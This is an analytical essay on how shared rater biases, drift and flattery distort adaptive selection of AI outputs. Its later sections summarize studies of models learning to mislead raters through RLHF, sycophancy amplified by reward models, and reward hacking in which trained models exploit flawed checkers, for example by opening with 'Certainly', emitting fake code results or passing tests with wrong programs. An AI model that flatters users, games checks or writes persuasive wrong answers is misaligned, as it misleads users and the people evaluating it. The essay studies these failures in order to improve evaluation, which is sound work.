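The common shift c cancels only if it is the same for the outputs being compared. If raters' standards change over time, c becomes c(t), and each output's average includes the average of c(t) over the times when people rated it. The measured difference between A and B is then

(θ_A − θ_B) + (c̄_A − c̄_B),

where c̄_A and c̄_B are those two averages. With equal allocation in random order, they are about the same. An adaptive rule decides when to rate each output, so they can differ, and the difference looks exactly like a bias in favour of one output.

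Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured such a drift on Chatbot Arena, where voters can say that both answers are bad. They used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%, and by 1.91 points a month in 2024.

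The share also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, the voter identifier in this data, so the change did not come only from new people arriving. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Controlling for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts didn't explain the rise.

Suppose approval of a single answer falls at the 2024 rate of 1.91 points a month, which is only a rough translation because the votes compare pairs. If a long-running test collects A's ratings on average 2.1 months after B's, the decline erases A's lead of 0.04. This could happen if A's early ratings are low by chance and the rule returns to it late. Collecting more ratings for A alone would make the error larger, because they would come later still.

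Raters' standards can also change within days or hours. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, one of two annotators marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. Because the items were in random order, the shift affected all groups of papers alike and distorted the overall rate more than the comparisons between groups. Adaptive sampling lacks this protection because it uses earlier ratings to choose what to rate next.

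Tiredness has a similar effect. In the data used in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), each person labelled 200 images in one session. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves. A rater who has stopped reading and answers at random approves half the time. If a tenth of A's late ratings are random, its late approval rate is 0.68 instead of 0.70, and that difference of 0.02 is half its lead over B.

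An adaptive rule might also cause drift by showing raters better and better outputs. Chen and colleagues looked for a short-term version of this effect and found that voters were no harsher just after seeing a stronger model. They think voters' standards rise slowly as people get used to better AI in general. If so, contrast between outputs is a smaller risk to a short test than tiredness or a change of raters.

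Standard rater models don't correct for any of this. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), they usually assume that a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order of the rater's judgments.

The simplest protection against drift is to rate all the remaining outputs in every round. Successive elimination and sequential halving do this, so drift affects A and B equally while both remain. LUCB is more vulnerable because it collects most of C's ratings early and keeps rating A throughout. If standards rise, C's early average is too high relative to A's, and LUCB wastes ratings on C.

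A fixed reference also protects against drift. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A team can do something similar by including the same unchanged output in every batch. That output needs plenty of ratings, because noise in its ratings enters every correction. The correction removes only the drift that all outputs share. If raters gradually tire of one style, the bias for outputs in that style changes and the reference doesn't correct it.

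### How much is flattery worth?

Even with random order, a large panel and stable standards, shared bias remains. Flattery is the best-measured example, and HUMAINE has the most votes.

A language model scored the conversations for flattery, length, substance and other features. Prolific then estimated how much a lead in each feature changed the odds of winning, adjusting for each model's overall strength. For a lead of one standard deviation, the standard deviation is that of the differences between paired answers. If those differences are normally distributed, about a third of pairs differ by at least that much.

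| Lead of one standard deviation in | Odds ratio before adjusting for model strength | Odds ratio after adjusting | Win rate after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (how well the answer achieves the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56.1% |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 | 52.8% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49.0% |

(The win rates are for two answers that are otherwise equal.)

Longer answers therefore had no advantage, contrary to a common belief about human raters, but more flattering answers had a small one. Because odds ratios multiply, the ratio of their logarithms shows how much of one feature offsets another. For flattery and substance, this is ln(1.12)/ln(1.28) = 0.46, so an answer that is one standard deviation more flattering can be 0.46 standard deviations worse in substance and still win half the time.

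That effect is small for a typical pair of answers but large for a close pair. In the running example, A leads B by 0.184 in Bradley-Terry strength, and one standard deviation of flattery adds ln(1.12) = 0.113 to an answer's measured strength. If B is one standard deviation more flattering than A, A's win rate falls from 54.6% to 51.8%, and the number of duels needed rises from about 320 to 2,200. A flattery lead of 1.6 standard deviations would cancel A's advantage, and a larger one would reverse the ranking.

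In the biased version of the example, B's approval rises from 0.66 to 0.72, which corresponds to B being about 2.5 standard deviations more flattering than A. A given answer would have a lead that large in fewer than one pair in a hundred, so flattery alone would rarely produce that much bias. But it can add to other biases, and Prolific also found that answers with well-judged confidence did slightly worse (odds ratio 0.91). If the two effects are separate, an answer that is one standard deviation more flattering and one standard deviation more overconfident gains 0.208 in strength, which is more than A's lead.

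In HUMAINE, the share of contests decided by surface features has also risen over time, from 6.6% towards 9%. Prolific attributes this to models becoming closer in substance, so that a small surface advantage decides more of the votes. It doesn't think the cause is that models have become more flattering, since newer models scored about the same for flattery as older ones. Adaptive rules send most ratings to these close contests.

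The odds ratio of 1.12 has a narrow confidence interval, 1.10 to 1.15, but it could still be biased. The flattery scores come from a language model, and random errors in them would make the effect look smaller than it is. The conversations were also live, so cause and effect could run the other way, with satisfied users drawing more praise from the model.

The adjustment for model strength is harder to interpret. Prolific attributes about 60% of the unadjusted effect to weak models that happen to flatter. But if flattering models were weaker, the unadjusted ratio would be lower than the adjusted one, and it is higher. Flattery may help some models win more often overall, in which case the adjustment would treat that help as model strength and remove part of the effect it is supposed to measure. The adjusted ratio of 1.12 may therefore be too low for a team choosing between models that flatter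 to different degrees.

Unmeasured biases may matter more than flattery. Prolific could predict the winner from the conversation only about 66% of the time, whatever method it tried. The unpredicted choices could reflect noise, personal taste or a bias that nobody has thought to score. Prolific plans to ask the same people to repeat the same comparisons, which would separate noise from stable preferences. It would not separate true quality from shared bias, because both would produce stable preferences.

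### Why studies of flattery disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that people had almost no preference for flattery. For each of 100 questions that express an opinion, they had a language model write two versions of the answer, one with added praise and agreement. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote favoured the flattering version about half the time. Language model judges favoured it roughly 75–85% of the time.

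*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated chatbot responses about 9–15% higher when the responses endorsed their actions than when they disapproved. In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who received endorsement rated the responses 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. In two experiments with imagined conflicts, the differences were 0.64 and 0.90 points.

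The width of the confidence interval in the live experiment implies that scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If scores are roughly normal, a random participant who received endorsement would give a higher score than a random participant who received disapproval about 59% of the time. This figure is easier to compare with a win rate, although no participant saw both kinds of response.

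| Study | Who received the flattery | What the flattering answer did | How people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | The rater | Scored one standard deviation higher for flattery | Chose between two models | 52.8% win rate |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Somebody else | Added praise and agreement to the same content | Chose between two versions | About 50% |
| Cheng and colleagues, live experiment | The rater, about a personal conflict | Endorsed the rater's conduct instead of disapproving | Scored one chatbot | 0.46 points higher, or roughly 59% |

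Chance could account for part of the disagreement. With 100 pairs, the margin of error around 50% is about 10 percentage points. If the added praise amounted to one standard deviation of flattery on Prolific's scale, the majority of three raters should favour it in about 54% of pairs, well within that margin. But the praise was probably much heavier than usual. At three standard deviations, the prediction is 62.5%, just outside the margin. Heavy flattery may also put people off, in which case doubling it wouldn't double its effect.

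Who receives the flattery probably matters too. Being told you were right in a quarrel is pleasant in a way that reading that a stranger was right to ask about modern art is not. Bharadwaj and colleagues also chose raters with experience of AI tasks and required detailed reasons, while HUMAINE draws its raters from the general population.

The studies define flattery differently. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. Their two chatbots also gave opposite advice, while Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to keep the content the same.

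Because the studies differ in all these ways, we can't tell from them which difference matters most. A team that pays outside raters to judge other people's prompts should probably expect less bias towards flattery than one that asks users to rate their own conversations. I would not assume the same for other surface features. In the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose an answer with a list over one without in 65.5% of cases, a much larger effect than flattery has in HUMAINE.

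Some of this may not be error. A list may make an answer easier to use, and some people want encouragement. Whether such a preference belongs in θ or in b depends on what the buyer wants to choose. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, there is a strong case for calling the preference for endorsement a bias. After the live conversation, people who had received endorsement felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they still gave the chatbot higher scores.

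### Confident answers and hidden mistakes

When the buyer wants accurate answers, expert checks can measure the bias directly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2024) had models write answers in a cautious, ordinary or assertive tone. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers. Compared with the researchers, the crowd underestimated the share of answers with factual errors by 5.3 percentage points for cautious answers, 16.2 for ordinary ones and 22.3 for assertive ones.

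An assertive answer therefore gained 17 points of apparent accuracy over a cautious one, which is more than four times the gap between A and B and far more than the effect of flattery in HUMAINE.

Training on human approval could make such errors more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, human approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but accuracy barely improved. Raters accepted 65.1% of wrong answers in one question-answering test, up from 41.0% before RLHF, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

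Later work has weakened the claim about RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward answers for being persuasive but not for being correct. With full passages, a newer model and some other changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

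Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the original experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF does so. I agree, and I think the 24-point increase is a poor estimate of the effect of normal training.

We can still learn about raters from the human judgements, regardless of how the model came to write persuasive wrong answers. Wen and colleagues paid people more for correct verdicts, yet most raters made more mistakes on the RLHF-trained model's outputs than on the original model's, and many accepted the same kind of mistake. A shared error of that size is plausible whenever raters have too little time to check an answer properly.

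### Are comparisons less biased than scores?

Comparisons remove both the common shift and the rater's severity. They also seem to resist drift. On Chatbot Arena in 2024, "both are bad" votes kept rising, but the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner showed no trend (Chen and colleagues estimated a change of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). This does not show whether comparisons also reduce shared bias.

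Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods mathematically in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. They started from a common model in which a rating equals the true reward plus a bias for that option plus noise, which is the equation at the start of this section with fewer terms. They rejected this model because the bias can put the options in the wrong order, and then no amount of data identifies the best one.

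In their own model, a function h̄ converts true reward into the average rating. They require h̄ to be strictly increasing, so a better option always has a higher average rating. Their example is h̄(r) = r². Options with true rewards of 0.10 and 0.06 then get average ratings of 0.010 and 0.0036, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.04 to 0.0064. The better option still has the higher average rating, but identifying it takes many more ratings.

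With this h̄, the expected loss from choosing by scores can fall as slowly as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of ratings, so halving the loss can take 16 times as many ratings. With comparisons that follow an unbiased Bradley-Terry model, the loss falls like n^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many. This advantage for comparisons assumes that people are biased when they score but not when they compare.

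Ji and colleagues therefore put the same h̄ into the Bradley-Terry model, so that the probability of choosing an option depends on its biased reward. The advantage disappeared. For two options with average ratings between 0 and 1 and rating noise of variance σ², they state that

(ratings needed) / (comparisons needed) < 0.25σ².

Scores would then need fewer judgements whenever σ² is 4 or less. That constant looks too favourable to scores, because the normal approximation for two close options gives a ratio of about σ² itself. But a yes-or-no rating has a variance of at most 1/4, so scores still need far fewer judgements under these assumptions.

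In the running example, A beats B only 51.0% of the time under this model, because the model uses the approval rates 0.70 and 0.66 directly as strengths. Reaching 5% error takes about 6,800 duels, compared with 1,470 ratings. The earlier figure of 320 duels came from using the log-odds of approval as strengths, which makes A's lead 0.184 instead of 0.04. So the result depends mostly on how well people can tell two answers apart when they see them side by side. Ji and colleagues take the practical success of comparisons as a sign that people are less biased when comparing, which is a reasonable guess, but the success could also come from people being better at telling close answers apart.

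Their model also leaves out the kind of bias that matters most here. Since h̄ depends only on true reward, two equally good answers always get the same average rating, even if one flatters the user and the other doesn't. If we add a separate bias to each output's strength, the log-odds that A beats B become

(s_A − s_B) + (b_A − b_B).

In a comparison, the biases toward two answers cancel only when they are equal, for example when both answers are equally flattering. Otherwise their difference remains, just as it does when two average scores are subtracted. Raters may notice flattery more easily when a plainer answer is next to it, which would make the biases smaller, but HUMAINE found an advantage for flattery in direct comparisons. The steady results on Chatbot Arena don't show that comparisons are unbiased, because a constant preference for confident prose would also produce steady results.

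## What happens to the guarantee when raters share a bias?

When raters share a bias, the guarantee for successive elimination applies to apparent quality instead of true quality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule returns the answer with the highest apparent quality, which may not be the best one. The guarantees for LUCB, Track-and-Stop and the fixed-budget rules change in the same way, because their proofs also depend only on the distribution of the ratings.

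### When the order reverses

The difference in apparent quality between A and B is

(θ_A + b_A) − (θ_B + b_B) = Δ − (b_B − b_A),

where Δ is the true gap. B overtakes A when b_B − b_A is larger than Δ. Since only the difference between the biases matters, over-approving B by 0.03 and under-approving A by 0.03 does as much damage as over-approving B alone by 0.06.

A bias difference of just over 0.04 is enough to put B ahead of A, while E would need a difference of more than 0.30. A small bias can therefore reverse only close candidates, and an adaptive rule gives those candidates most of the ratings. The same condition applies to duels, with Bradley-Terry strengths in place of approval rates. Most theory of duels omits this problem. Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025) note in *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits* that related work had focused on unbiased feedback.

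In the biased version of the running example, the bias difference is 0.06 and the gap is 0.04, so B appears to lead by 0.02. More ratings then make the wrong choice more likely:

| Ratings of each answer | Chance of preferring B to A, no bias | Chance of preferring B to A, B over-approved by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 84% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 99.9% |

A fixed-confidence rule with δ = 0.05 returns B at least 95% of the time. A cautious buyer who lowers δ to 0.01 raises that minimum to 99%.

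The number of ratings needed depends on the size of the apparent gap, not its direction. For successive elimination, a typical run looks like this:

| Over-approval of B | Apparent quality of B | Answer returned | Ratings each for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | A | 33,500 |
| 0.02 | 0.68 | A | 149,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.70 | None, because A and B appear tied | No limit |
| 0.06 | 0.72 | B | 149,000 |
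| 0.08 | 0.74 | B | 33,500 |

Biases of 0.02 and 0.06 lengthen the test equally, but only the larger one reverses the result, so the length of a test doesn't show whether its answer is right. In the biased example, successive elimination would need about 302,000 ratings in total to return the wrong answer, four times as many as it needs to return the right one without bias. Track-and-Stop would need about 68,000 instead of 17,000.

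### Why no rule can avoid this

A cleverer rule can't solve the problem if it has only the ratings to work with. Consider two possible worlds, with C, D and E the same in both:

| | True quality of A | True quality of B | Bias on B | Apparent quality of A | Apparent quality of B | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.72 | A |
| World 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.72 | B |

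Each rating of B is a yes with probability 0.72 in both worlds, and the other answers' ratings also have the same distribution in both. Any rule based on the ratings therefore returns A with the same probability p_A in both worlds, and B with the same probability p_B. It errs with probability 1 − p_A in World 1 and 1 − p_B in World 2. These add up to 2 − (p_A + p_B), which is at least 1, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds.

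The proof doesn't depend on how the rule allocates ratings, when it stops or whether it uses randomness. It also agrees with Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound, in which each rating of B provides d(0.72, 0.72) = 0 units of evidence about which world is real, so no number of ratings is enough.

If shared biases can be any size, the same ratings are consistent with any of the five answers being the best. Any rule for choosing an answer from these ratings will return at least one of the five with probability 20% or less. If that answer is the best, the rule is wrong at least 80% of the time.

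In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the two-world result. In their setting, a language model scores chatbots and other service systems cheaply but with biases that vary between systems, and human experts provide the correct verdicts. They show that for any rule using only the model's scores, two situations exist that produce identical observations but have different best systems. They warn that collecting more of these scores can "amplify confidence in the wrong choice". Ratings from people who share a bias have the same weakness.

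This is a worst-case result, and the ratings are still useful. For example, they rule out worlds in which B's apparent value is 0.60. But they can't change the odds between World 1 and World 2. Someone who starts out believing World 2 is three times as likely as World 1 should still believe that after a million ratings. Any reason to favor one world has to come from outside the ratings, such as a limit on how large the bias could be.

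A minority of raters can produce a bias of this size. If 18% of raters approved B whatever its quality and the rest judged it correctly, B's approval rate would rise from 0.66 to 0.72. If the biased raters also rejected A whatever its quality, 4% of raters would be enough to put B ahead.

*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) studies this kind of error, in which each sample has a fixed chance of coming from an arbitrary distribution instead of the arm's own. The paper looks for the arm with the highest median, because arbitrary samples can shift an average by any amount. With yes-or-no ratings, however, the approval rate shifts by at most ε if a share ε of the ratings is arbitrary. The paper also shows that similar arms can be impossible to tell apart even with infinitely many samples, and its guarantees cover only arms that remain separated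 under the worst contamination.

### What adaptive rating adds to the problem

Equal allocation fails for the same reason. With 1,500 ratings in total across the five answers in the biased example, it puts B ahead of A about 71% of the time, compared with about 76% for sequential halving. The rate is higher for sequential halving because it gives A and B extra ratings, which reduce the noise that sometimes puts A ahead by luck. With 15,000 ratings in total, equal allocation puts B ahead 96% of the time and sequential halving 99%.

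Most of the damage therefore comes from the bias itself. Adaptive rating does more harm when a bias is temporary, because a rule may drop an answer before the bias has passed. Suppose the first raters come from a group that under-approves A by 0.14, while later raters judge it correctly. At first A appears to have an approval rate of 0.56, which is 0.10 below B's. If the first group supplies enough of the ratings, successive elimination drops A after about 4,570 ratings per answer. If A had stayed in the test until every answer had 33,500 ratings, those early ratings would have lowered its average by only 0.019, and it would still have led B by 0.021. LUCB doesn't drop answers for good, but it may not return to A either, because it rates only the leader and the answer with the highest upper bound among the rest.

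Fixed-confidence rules also report a confidence level with their result. A buyer who compares averages of 0.72 and 0.70 may suspect that the difference is too small to trust. A rule that reports B as the best answer with 95% confidence removes that doubt, even though the 5% accounts only for noise. An ordinary significance test after equal allocation would mislead the buyer in the same way. But adaptive rules are attractive because they can reach that confidence with fewer ratings when candidates are close, which is also when a small bias is enough to make the reported result false.

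### Bias that grows with past choices

Some biases depend on what the rule has already selected. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models a hiring committee whose members prefer people like themselves. Each arm is a group of candidates with similar traits, and the people hired help choose later hires. The expected feedback on an arm is its true value multiplied by a weight that rises with the arm's share of past selections.

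In the simplest case, an output's weight equals its share of past picks. If a committee choosing between A and B had picked each half the time, A would appear to score 0.35 and B 0.33. Once B's share passes 51.5%, B appears better, so the committee picks it more often and its weight rises further. A short run of luck for B at the start can be enough to set off this cycle.

Faw and colleagues proved that in this setting UCB, which always picks the arm with the highest upper bound, can fail to identify the best arm with a probability that doesn't shrink over time. They also simulated UCB and two other reward-maximizing rules on arms with true values of 0.6 and 0.4. In some cases, each rule chose the worse arm more than half the time, even when the starting bias favoured the better one.

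A version of successive elimination works much better. In each round, it selects every remaining arm equally often and uses only that round's feedback. The weights are then nearly equal, so the arms appear in their true order, but all the gaps shrink. With five answers and a weight equal to the share, each weight is about 1/5 and the gap between A and B falls from 0.04 to 0.008. If the noise stays the same, separating them takes 25 times as many ratings. Faw and colleagues proved that most of this increase is unavoidable, even for a rule designed with exact knowledge of how the bias works. Dividing each observation by its weight would remove the bias but magnify the noise.

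Raters of AI answers might behave like this committee if they come to like the style they see most often, though the paper has no data on such raters. Equal treatment wouldn't help with a fixed preference for B. The model doesn't include such a preference, because its starting biases fade as selections accumulate and the weight depends on an arm's share in the same way for every arm.

Earlier ratings can also influence later ones directly, for example when people see how many others have liked an answer. *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback* (Tang and Ho, 2019) studies two versions of this herding.

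In one version, a rater's chance of approving an answer is wθ + (1 − w)ρ, where θ is the answer's quality and ρ is its average approval so far. The average still converges to θ, so the answers end up in the right order, but it takes longer. With w = 1/4, the error bound proved by Tang and Ho shrinks like n^(−1/4) after n ratings, so halving the error can take 16 times as many ratings.

In the other version, raters give the average more weight as it includes more ratings. After n ratings, the chance of approval is (mθ + nρ)/(m + n), where m is the weight of the rater's own experience. The average converges to a random value because chance results in the first few ratings have a lasting effect. Even with unlimited ratings, it is only as reliable as the average of m + 1 independent ones. If m is 100, B has about a 27% chance of finishing ahead of A, however long the test runs. Tang and Ho proved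 that no bandit rule can reliably learn which arm is best from such feedback.

Hiding earlier ratings from raters prevents herding. Tang and Ho show that a platform needs to hide them only from an early portion of its users, provided that those users then judge without bias. A team that pays raters can hide them from every rater. Hiding ratings does not remove a bias that each rater already has.

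### Choosing from many candidates

With five fixed answers, the largest bias might happen to fall on a poor one and do no harm. As the pool grows, it becomes more likely that some good candidate also has a large bias in its favour. Suppose that all candidates have the same true quality, their biases are independent and normally distributed around zero, and there are so many ratings that no noise is left. The winner is then simply the candidate with the largest bias:

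| Candidates | Expected bias of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the biases have a standard deviation of 0.03, raters overrate the best-looking of 16 candidates by 0.053 on average, and the best-looking of 100 by 0.075.

This is an example of the *optimizer's curse*, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). People who choose the option with the highest estimate tend to choose one whose estimate is too high. It is also called the winner's curse, and it arises from noise as well as bias.

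Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the part due to noise. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and kept a new version when it scored better on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final version's score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on other items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Testing the starting and final versions on new items removed the average error in the reported improvement.

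New ratings don't remove a shared bias. If a team tests B again with new raters who have the same preference, B's approval will again be about 0.72. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example of this problem in predictive models. A model of the wrong form can be very accurate on past data and still greatly overestimate the option it ranks highest. Choosing an option with one half of the data and checking it with the other doesn't prevent this, because the model has the wrong form in both halves.

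Candidates usually differ in quality too, so selection isn't wasted. Let true quality have standard deviation s and bias have standard deviation σ, both normal and independent. A share s²/(s² + σ²) of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is then real, and the rest is bias. With s = 0.05 and σ = 0.03, the real share is 74%:

| Candidates | Winner's true lead over the average | Winner's bias | True lead of the best candidate |
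|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.076 | 0.027 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.108 | 0.039 | 0.125 |

Going from 16 to 100 candidates gives a better winner, but raters overrate it more and it is further behind the best available. The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average with a hierarchical Bayesian model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) finds this approach in both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later. Here it would multiply every candidate's lead by 0.74. The buyer would get a realistic estimate of the winner's quality, but the winner would be the same, because shrinking every lead by the same factor doesn't change their order.

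These calculations may be too pessimistic for candidates from a single model, which often share a style and therefore a bias. If their biases correlate at 0.75, the numbers in the table for candidates of equal quality fall by half. The calculations may be too optimistic if a few candidates have extreme biases, as is likely in a large pool. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports that a weaker automatic evaluator became more likely to pick the wrong response as the number of candidates grew to between 16 and 64.

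An overrated winner can also block later improvements. If B is in use with an apparent quality of 0.72, a new answer that raters judge correctly has to exceed 0.72 to replace it. An answer with a true quality of 0.71 would lose, although it is 0.05 better than B. Hu and Tang call this effect *lock-in* when noise causes it. With 16 test items, measured gains over a version that had already won a selection were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points in a model without lock-in. They consider this consistent with lock-in but not proof of it. In the one setting they tried, drawing new items for every round didn't increase the final improvement.

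### How much does a wrong choice cost?

A buyer might reply that these mistakes are cheap. If B wins on apparent quality, then θ_B + b_B is at least θ_A + b_A, and rearranging this gives

θ_A − θ_B ≤ b_B − b_A.

The quality lost by choosing B is therefore at most the difference between the biases. In the example, that difference is 0.06 and the loss is 0.04, or four approvals in a hundred. A buyer would choose E over A only if raters overrated E by at least 0.30 relative to A. A tolerance of ε can increase the loss by up to ε.

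This is a good reply when a team makes one choice and has reason to believe the biases are small. It is also a reason not to spend much on separating close candidates. Tossing a coin between A and B would lose 0.02 on average, while collecting 10,000 biased ratings of each would lose 0.04, because the ratings would almost certainly lead the team to choose B.

Small losses can add up when a team makes thousands of choices and trains a model on them. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and flattering and plain answers are equally good. In each round, raters choose the better answer in random pairs, and the team trains the model to produce each kind as often as it won. If raters make only random errors, these cancel over many pairs and the share of flattering answers stays near 50%. But if a flattering answer beats a plain one 52.8% of the time, the rate Prolific found for a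 one-standard-deviation lead in flattery, the share rises to 64% after 10 rounds and 94% after 50.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found the same tendency in an idealized model of RLHF. In that model, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βr), where r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one kind of response receives an undeserved extra reward b, its odds against an equally good alternative are multiplied by exp(βb). A 50% share rises to 73% when βb = 1 and to 95% when βb = 3. Because the effect depends on the product βb, even a small bias can have a large effect if the optimization is strong enough.

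Shapira and colleagues also analysed best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. With N = 16, selection makes a response at the 99th percentile of reward about 14 times as likely, while one at the median is almost never picked. Any trait overrepresented among the highest-reward responses, including flattery, therefore becomes more common.

To see how often this happens, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that agreed received the higher average reward. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on these questions, where the rewards were biased, and less common on the others.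 *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in raters' state can bias a reward model in the same way.

Experiments with automatic checkers separate the effects of noise and bias more cleanly, because the researchers control the errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that sometimes gave the wrong verdict. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. In other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and stopped improving too early. When it was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with made-up results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the "python" model's accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6%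 with a correct checker.

The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the correct number. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept only those on one side of that number, it made fewer errors, but the trained model was worse, apparently because the errors now pushed the model in one direction.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, though their review includes exceptions in both directions. In one study, flipping 10% of individual verdicts at random lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and in another, a model's training collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. Incomplete software tests, however, inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems. These results all come from automatic checkers.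 People may notice if a model starts every answer with the same word, so human raters' biases are probably harder to exploit this crudely.

Raters are less likely to notice a defect that takes time or expertise to find. The reply that a wrong choice loses little then fails even for a single choice, because it relies on A and B being close in true quality, and a rating test shows only that they are close in apparent quality. Suppose B is a computer program with a hidden security flaw, and only 10% of people would approve of it if they knew about the flaw. If its apparent quality is 0.72, its bias is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. The bound still holds, but under it the loss can now be as large as 0.62, and the actual loss compared with A is 0.60.

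Such defects can get past automatic tests as well as people. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a program change that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. In factual answers, the hidden defect may be a mistake that the raters also believe. Shapira and colleagues point out that a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the response that repeats it. They suspect this is most common when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but they haven't tested it.

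## What can still be guaranteed if the size of the bias is bounded?

If a shared bias can be any size, ratings alone can't rule out any of the answers. Suppose instead that the bias on each answer is known to be at most U in either direction. With unlimited ratings, an answer's average settles at its apparent quality, so its true quality must be within U of that value. More ratings can't narrow this range, but if one answer's range lies entirely above all the others, that answer is the best.

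Economists call a quantity *partially identified* when unlimited data would narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Altschuler and colleagues give the example of a survey that asks people only which decade they were born in. However many people reply, nobody can work out their median age to the year.

### Corruption in a fixed share of ratings

Altschuler and colleagues derive U from ε, the chance that any one rating is corrupted. The corrupted ratings can follow any distribution, which can differ between answers and change over time.

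Suppose the honest scores for one answer are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Corrupting 10% of the scores can leave the observed scores spread evenly between −1.11 and 1.11. But if the honest scores had all been 0.11 higher or lower, different corrupted scores could have produced the same observations. The true median could therefore be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.11, even after infinitely many scores.

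The size of U depends on what the source of the corruption, which the paper calls the adversary, is able to do:

| Adversary | What it can do | U for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Sets the distributions of the corrupted scores in advance | s·ε/(2(1−ε)) |
| Prescient | Picks the corrupted scores after seeing all the honest ones, past and future | s·ε/(2(1−ε)) |
| Malicious | Also influences which scores to corrupt, depending on their honest values | s·ε |

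(Here s measures how spread out the honest scores are near their median. For evenly spread scores, it is the width of their range.)

Foresight alone gives the adversary no advantage, while control over which scores to corrupt can at most double U.

These medians are of little use for yes-or-no ratings. The median is "yes" whenever more than half of the raters approve, so A, B and C all have the same median. The average works better, since corruption moves it by at most ε. How many raters it takes to move the average by a given amount depends on the type of corruption. Raising B's average from 0.66 to 0.72 takes 18% of raters if they approve of B whatever its quality, but only 6% if all of them would otherwise have said no.

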